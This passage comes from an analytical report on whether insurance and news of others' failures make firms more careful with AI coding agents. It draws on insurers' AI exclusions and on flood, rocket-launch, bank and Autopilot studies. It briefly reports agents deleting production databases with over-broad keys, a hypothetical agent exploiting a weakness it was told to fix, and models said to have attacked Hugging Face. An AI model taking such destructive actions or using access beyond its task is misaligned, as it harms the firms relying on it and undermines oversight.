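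W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for other policies, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a firm's professional work harmed a client. The exclusion's proposed wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

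The number of customers who have lost cover is unclear. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, cites a company that tracks filings, which found that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected under 1%. Many of the rest may have been pending.

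An approved exclusion may also go unused. Big "I" describes an approved form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may attach only to some policies. AIG obtained the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to use it. A Verisk vice president who helped write the standard exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

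The standard exclusions would have made little difference to the failures in this report's case studies. General liability insurance pays when a customer or passer-by claims for an injury or damaged property, so it would not normally pay a firm for deleting its own database. ISO had also removed many digital losses from this cover over the previous two decades. Berkley's wording matters more, because an insurer using it could probably have refused the claim if a car rental firm had sued PocketOS over lost bookings.

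Lawsuits seem to have prompted the exclusions more than deleted databases did. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, said that most AI litigation so far had involved issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. ISO later began drafting separate exclusions for agents. Verisk confirmed this on July 10, which was 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The drafting became public, and may have begun, after the PocketOS deletion became famous, but CSIS does not connect the two.

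### Who would pay for an agent's mistake?

Cyber insurance is the existing policy most likely to cover a deleted database, since it can pay for restoring systems and for lost business. But most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorized access, and an agent usually has permission to be in the system. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair weaknesses, but that exploits one instead and exposes sensitive data. The company has a loss, but there may have been no hacker and no unauthorized access at the start.

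Coverage may also depend on how a policy defines a "user". According to CSIS, a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does. Two firms could therefore have the same accident and only one be covered, because of a definition neither had thought about.

Cyber insurers have mostly responded by clarifying their policy wording rather than excluding AI, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The insurer QBE said it would still cover an AI-related event that led to a conventional cyber incident. That leaves open whether it would cover the loss when an agent with a valid key deletes data.

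Some insurers have considered covering AI losses but paying much less for them. Life Insurance International summarizes a Financial Times report on draft wordings from QBE and the Lloyd's insurer Beazley that would limit payouts for certain AI losses to about 10% of the policy's value. On a $1 million policy, a firm that lost $500,000 would get about $100,000. Beazley said the changes were still in development and not in any active policy, and QBE denied that it was retreating from AI risks. Both companies want to keep selling cyber insurance, so they have reason to sound willing to cover AI.

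There is a small specialist market for insurance specifically against AI failures. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and Armilla, backed by two insurers in the Lloyd's market, offers up to $25 million. Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. Its policy pays when a system fails to meet an agreed accuracy or error rate, so it protects better against many small mistakes than against a single severe one. If the agreed success rate were 99%, the policy would not pay if an agent completed 9,999 of 10,000 tasks but deleted the customer database during the other.

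Customers may struggle to prove whose mistake caused a loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying AI model, because one defect could hit thousands of customers at once. But they concede that it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's bad configuration without detailed logs. After an accident like PocketOS's, the insurer could blame the model while the developer blamed the customer's overly powerful key. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that developers will argue that customers gave agents too much access.

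No insurer appears to have publicly confirmed paying a claim for an agent's error. Some may have paid privately, but the public cannot learn from those payments. Insurers cannot learn much from published failures either, because public incident databases rarely, if ever, include exact costs, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Do riskier permissions cost more?

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it gets and what it can access. They suggest setting the premium by starting with the expected loss, adjusting for the customer's safeguards and industry, and adding a charge for failures that could hit many customers at once. They also want premiums to reflect how much a firm uses AI, because a company's size is a poor guide to how many agents it runs.

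These are mostly recommendations, but some insurers have started asking related questions. Beazley's underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to offer cover, now ask about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that insurers are watching whether agents have broad permissions and whether safeguards apply before the agents act. A question about permissions affects behavior only if the answer changes the price or terms of cover, and neither account gives an example of that happening.

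AIUC comes closest to connecting autonomy and price. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched with a safety standard for agents (AIUC-1), audits and insurance, and presented financial incentives as a way to reduce risk. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggested that evidence about high-risk uses should cover agents' permissions and the points where a person must approve actions. AIUC sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in such evidence. Neither source shows what a customer saves by requiring approval.

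Published prices don't show whether insurance discourages risky autonomy. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, specialist policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Those prices could vary with the customer's size and the amount of cover rather than with how much freedom the customer's agents have. A researcher could test this by asking insurers for quotes for two otherwise identical firms, one with unrestricted agents and one that reviews its agents' production changes.

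For ordinary policies, insurers often lack the information they would need. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI, according to CSIS. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different businesses, and underwriters may have turned away the worst ones, but the gap suggests some underwriters are too confident.

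An insurer that did require approval steps might not reduce its risk much. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so a firm could meet the requirement with someone who clicks "yes". Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often reviewers override an agent, which would make it harder for a firm to look careful by accident. A key with narrow permissions, a tested backup with a second provider, and a company-wide block on bypass mode are all easier to check than human review.

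Even a well-designed discount may not influence the developer who chooses the settings, because the finance department pays the premium once a year and the developer decides in a few seconds whether to turn on bypass mode. The company would first have to turn the discount's conditions into a rule for developers.

### Exclusions and firms without cover

An exclusion might make a firm more careful because the firm then bears the whole loss. In the earlier example, a firm without cover has an expected loss of $10,000 a year with unrestricted agents and $2,500 with review, so review saves it an average of $7,500 a year. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions can reduce moral hazard in this way.

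But an exclusion can only make a firm more cautious if the firm knows about it, and the insurance trade press and consumer sites say that many don't. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, says that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover, and MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* says many small business owners are unaware that their policies may now exclude AI. These are general statements rather than survey results, and they appear in publications whose readers and advertisers include people selling insurance. If they are right, exclusions have left some firms uninsured without making them more cautious.

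A blanket exclusion such as Berkley's also removes cover from firms that review every production change, just as it does from firms that run agents in bypass mode. The filing trackers cited by Big "I" expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and can document. That would reward transparency but not necessarily caution, because a firm could disclose that its agents run unsupervised.

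CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, since many businesses won't take on activities they can't insure. It bases this mainly on other industries, such as shipping, where oil tankers could not dock without insurance. Most software firms face no such barrier to running a coding agent. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but they gave errors and malfunctions as the reason, not a lack of insurance.

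Demand for special cover looks strong in surveys but weak in practice. Over 90% of corporate insurance buyers told the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that they needed cover for generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. At 10%, a firm that pays $20,000 a year for its existing policies would pay an extra $2,000, far less than the $15,400 premium for unrestricted agents in the example. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies data to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies.

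A small firm that buys cover may get only a tiny reward for caution. If it pays $400 a year and gets a 25% discount for good safeguards, it saves $100, the cost of one hour of the engineer's time, while a solo developer with no policy gets no discount.

Users without insurance usually can't pass the loss to the AI company either. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that had paid $2,400 could recover at most $2,400 for a lost database. The limit should encourage users to be careful, but it was already in the contract when they chose their settings.

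### What cyber insurers achieved after ransomware

A surge of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's data until they pay, caused heavy losses for cyber insurers in 2020 and 2021. Insurers responded by raising premiums sharply and increasingly requiring minimum security controls, the best known being multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues report that insurers also offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

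They argue that insurers' requirements and advice reduced losses. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses among insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This fits their argument, but the gap may also exist because insured firms had better security to begin with or because insurers turned away firms with the weakest security.

Their other evidence is that some cyber insurers spend a much smaller share of their premiums on claims than others. Among the 20 largest groups in the American market, the five with the lowest shares spent an average of 29%, and the gap between the best and worst five widened from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020. Trout and colleagues think accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences. But they sorted the insurers by the result they wanted to explain, so the best five would look good even if luck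 caused all the differences. An insurer can also lower its share by charging more. One that pays $40 million in claims spends 40% of its premiums on them if it collects $100 million, and 67% if it collects $60 million.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who study cyber insurance, were more critical in 2025. As CSIS summarizes their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and their requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped finance ransomware attacks. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance makes customers more secure, and that competition can weaken insurers' standards when premiums are falling.

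The requirements also spread after insurers had paid claims for many attacks, rather than in response to news of a few. If agent insurance follows the same course, insurers may demand stricter permissions only once claims for agents' errors become common. Trout and colleagues want insurers to move sooner by testing agents themselves and getting usage data from AI companies, including data on whether agents stop at their human checkpoints. Such data would also let insurers detect when a firm turns on bypass mode after passing its yearly questionnaire.

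Copying the old requirements would not be enough. Multi-factor authentication keeps intruders out, but the agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS already had access. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. However, her company sells an alternative, and AI incidents include much more than agents' mistakes, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often those controls would fail to stop an agent from deleting a database.

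## What happened after accidents in other fields

The best-known failures of AI agents date from 2025 and 2026, but records of floods, rocket launches and bank failures go back decades. Researchers have used those records to compare how people and organizations behaved before and after a failure. Some studies also cover people who only heard about the failure.

### Flood insurance

American home insurance doesn't cover flooding, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal program. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked those purchases before and after large regional floods between 1990 and 2007. The government sets prices by location and doesn't raise them after a flood, so price can't explain a change in purchases.

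Flood insurance purchases held steady in the years before a flood. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. At the peak, a town that started with 1,000 policies would have had about 1,090, so even a local disaster led few more people to buy insurance.

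Gallagher also looked at communities that stayed dry but got the same local television news as a flooded one. Their flood insurance purchases rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded communities. These homeowners are the closest match to developers who read about a stranger's deleted database, and their response suggests that bad news from elsewhere can make people slightly more careful for several years.

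Communities that had not flooded were poor judges of whether the news applied to them, though. Those far from the flood responded as strongly as those close to it, and communities responded no more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own. In the communities that flooded, expensive floods had no more effect than less expensive ones.

Insurance is also a mild form of caution. Gallagher found no county-level evidence that more people moved away after a flood. Buying a policy and staying is closer to repair than to deterrence, because homeowners remain exposed to floods but add protection.

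To explain why the effect faded, Gallagher tested the same kind of Bayesian calculation as in the example about unreported agent failures. A homeowner who gave equal weight to 50 years of flood records would hardly react to one more flood. The purchases fit better if people give less weight to older records. The invented figures below compare the two weightings for a county that floods about once a decade.

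| Estimated chance of a flood each year | Every year counts equally | Each year counts 10% less than the one after it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new flood | 10% | 10% |
| Just after it | 11.8% | 19% |
| Five dry years later | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Ten dry years later | 9.8% | 6.6% |

Flood insurance purchases may fall back because people forget the flood or because newcomers never knew about it. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but the pattern was not statistically different in counties with more people moving in. Like Gallagher's study, *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) finds that recent floods raise purchases only briefly. It covers 153 counties in Georgia over three decades.

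By contrast, after more than 400 American banks failed in the financial crisis, depositors in the affected local markets became more sensitive to how risky a bank was, and the change lasted, according to Lamers in *Depositor Discipline and Bank Failures in Local Markets During the Financial Crisis*. One possible reason it lasted is that staying with a safer bank costs little, while a flood policy costs money every year.

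The same distinction matters for agents. If a developer deletes a key with too much access after reading about PocketOS, the protection lasts until someone creates another like it, even if the fear is gone in a week. Reading every permission prompt requires a new decision many times a day, so flood insurance is a better guide to that habit than to deleting a key.

### Rocket launches and banks

In 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up. The next year, foam broke off *Columbia* and caused an accident that destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. NASA grounded its shuttles, and an investigation recommended 29 changes. Vinit Desai, who studies how organizations learn, thinks NASA responded differently because it counted the first flight as a success and the second as a failure,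 according to CU Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

Desai and Peter Madsen tested this idea on more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which over 400 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. A year later, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. They learned little from near misses.

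If organizations kept forgetting at the same rate, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years. NASA lost *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*, and an article from UT Austin (2016) attributes the second loss to gradual forgetting as deadlines regained importance. The article also cites BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 five years later.

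However, the statistical method behind the launch results can produce apparent learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that predict the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. It applies this method to 1,000 simulated attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure. Each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, which is more than the entire 1% risk.

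The error arises because the data consist of runs of successes that each end in a failure. Within a run, failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, since the only failure comes last. The predicted risk then has to drop at the start of the next run, when only the number of past failures has changed. As a result, past failures appear to make the organization safer.

The paper doesn't reanalyze the launches, and the other variables in the launch study may have reduced the problem. But a different method, which looks at the next few operations after a failed liver transplant, produced little evidence that surgeons learned from failure. The launch study also concerns organizations' own accidents, so even if it is right, it is better evidence of how Amazon might respond to the Kiro outage than of how Amazon's competitors might.

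Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that, judging by which banks survived, American commercial banks learned more from the troubles of nearby banks and thrifts (savings institutions) than from those of distant ones. The banks also learned more from others' near-failures than from outright failures, possibly because a bank that recovers shows others what works as well as what went wrong.

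This seems to contradict the laboratory finding that near misses make people bolder, possibly because an experimental near miss ends well by luck, while a bank close to collapse is probably in visible trouble for some time. Survival is also an imperfect measure of learning. A bank can last longer because it became more careful or because it gained customers from a failed neighbor.

For software companies, the nearest equivalent of a neighborhood is a shared supplier, so other Railway customers should have learned the most from PocketOS's failure.

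### Drivers and partial automation

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed while the driver keeps watch. Like an agent with auto-approve on, it leaves a person responsible for catching its mistakes.

Fatal crashes have changed what people say about self-driving cars. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The next month, 73% of American drivers told AAA, a motoring organization, that they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car, up from 63% in December. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) also reports that the figure was 78% in early 2017, so the crash reversed only part of an earlier decline in fear. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 had less effect. After news of it, awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 percentage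 points and interest in it fell by about three, according to Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016).

Most of these people had probably never used the technology. For people who had, the best evidence is a remark by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in Electrek's *Tesla can detect dips in Autopilot usage by its fleet* (2018). He said that Autopilot's share of miles driven was rising steadily, but that "when there's negative news in the press, it dips". An interrupted time series of agent use might also show brief dips in a rising trend. Musk gave no figures for the dips, and he had a reason to emphasize them, because he was arguing that the press endangered Tesla's customers by scaring them away from Autopilot.

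Musk also said that serious accidents on Autopilot almost always involved experienced drivers who had become complacent. Research on new users shows how quickly such habits can form. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the American road safety institute IIHS, describes a study of 14 people, all new to partial automation, who drove a Tesla for a month. If the car didn't detect their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then set off alarms, and finally stopped and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

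Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to prevent an escalation by nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, another case in which a few people accounted for much of the risk.

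IIHS also followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The groups had different software and the researchers recruited them differently, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

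Neither study measured reactions to a crash, but they do show that a warning has to overcome the effect of a month of safe trips. Claude Code users who click through permission prompts resemble the drivers who nudge the wheel, since both satisfy a check without paying the attention it is meant to ensure. But developers can often make that attention unnecessary by giving the agent a test copy of the data, while drivers have to stay alert because they are on a public road.

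The design of a car's partial automation also seems to affect how cautious drivers are. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Some had systems that stayed on when the driver steered, while others had systems that switched off. Owners whose systems stayed on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-off in situations that most drivers would find unnerving. These are stated intentions, and people who buy different cars may drive differently regardless of the system.

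### When did other people's failures teach something?

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA faced an investigation with the power to examine its records and publish the findings. No independent body appears to have published an investigation of any of the four coding-agent cases, so important facts can go unreported. Readers who relied on Grigorev's post-mortem, for example, would not have learned that he used bypass mode, one of the easiest settings to change. Australia did order a forensic investigation of the Medicare breach, but that was an attack on a government system.

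When no one is required to report failures, the most severe ones may be the hardest to hear about. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that people learn from a biased sample because they mostly see organizations that survived. A small firm that closed after an agent destroyed its only customer database would not give talks a few months later, as Lemkin did.

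The evidence that people learn more from victims who resemble them is mixed. Banks learned more from nearby failures, but homeowners ignored whether the flooded county was like their own. Bank managers watch competitors as part of their job, while homeowners heard about a flood on the evening news. A company with a team responsible for its cloud systems may respond like a bank and check its keys against Railway's explanation. A developer who scrolls past Crane's post is more like the homeowners and may feel uneasy without checking anything specific.

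People and companies don't always learn more from larger losses. People bought no more insurance after expensive floods than after less expensive ones, and banks learned more from near-failures than from failures. The size of a loss may matter mainly because a large one forces someone to investigate. The two deletions of Railway volumes resemble *Atlantis* and *Columbia* in this respect. The first deletion ended in a closed forum thread, and the second led to a fix within a week.

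A rule or a supplier can make up for people's failure to learn on their own. Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011. They found that how quickly an airline learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies such as regulators monitored it. An airline that dismisses a competitor's crash may still have to change its procedures. Nothing comparable requires a software firm to narrow its agents' permissions after another firm loses a database.

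In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. By January 2026, Tesla had fixed 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). News coverage alone would probably not have changed the settings of so many drivers. Suppliers of coding agents can reach their users as easily as Tesla can.

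But reaching users is not enough, as the recall also shows. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes and concerns from its own tests of fixed cars. Part of the fix applied only if owners opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. It isn't possible to tell from the 20 crashes whether the recall reduced the accident rate without knowing how many miles were driven before and after. Anthropic's August default had a similar gap, because people who had chosen bypass mode as their default kept it unless they agreed to switch. An agent's vendor can also use the same power to loosen controls for everyone, and it doesn't need a failure or a regulator's approval to do so.

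The risk of a flood in a given county changes little from one decade to the next, so homeowners who discount old floods are making a mistake. Vendors of coding agents, however, replace their models every few months, so a failure from last year may be weak evidence of how often the current model runs a destructive command. Developers can therefore reasonably give old failures somewhat less weight, but they have to do the same for old successes. A developer who dismisses the PocketOS deletion because it involved Claude Opus 4.6 should also discount their own uneventful sessions with that model.

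Some lessons from an AI agent's failure still apply after the model is retired. The key used to delete PocketOS's data gave too much access, regardless of which model found it, so a Railway customer with a similar key still has the same reason to replace it.
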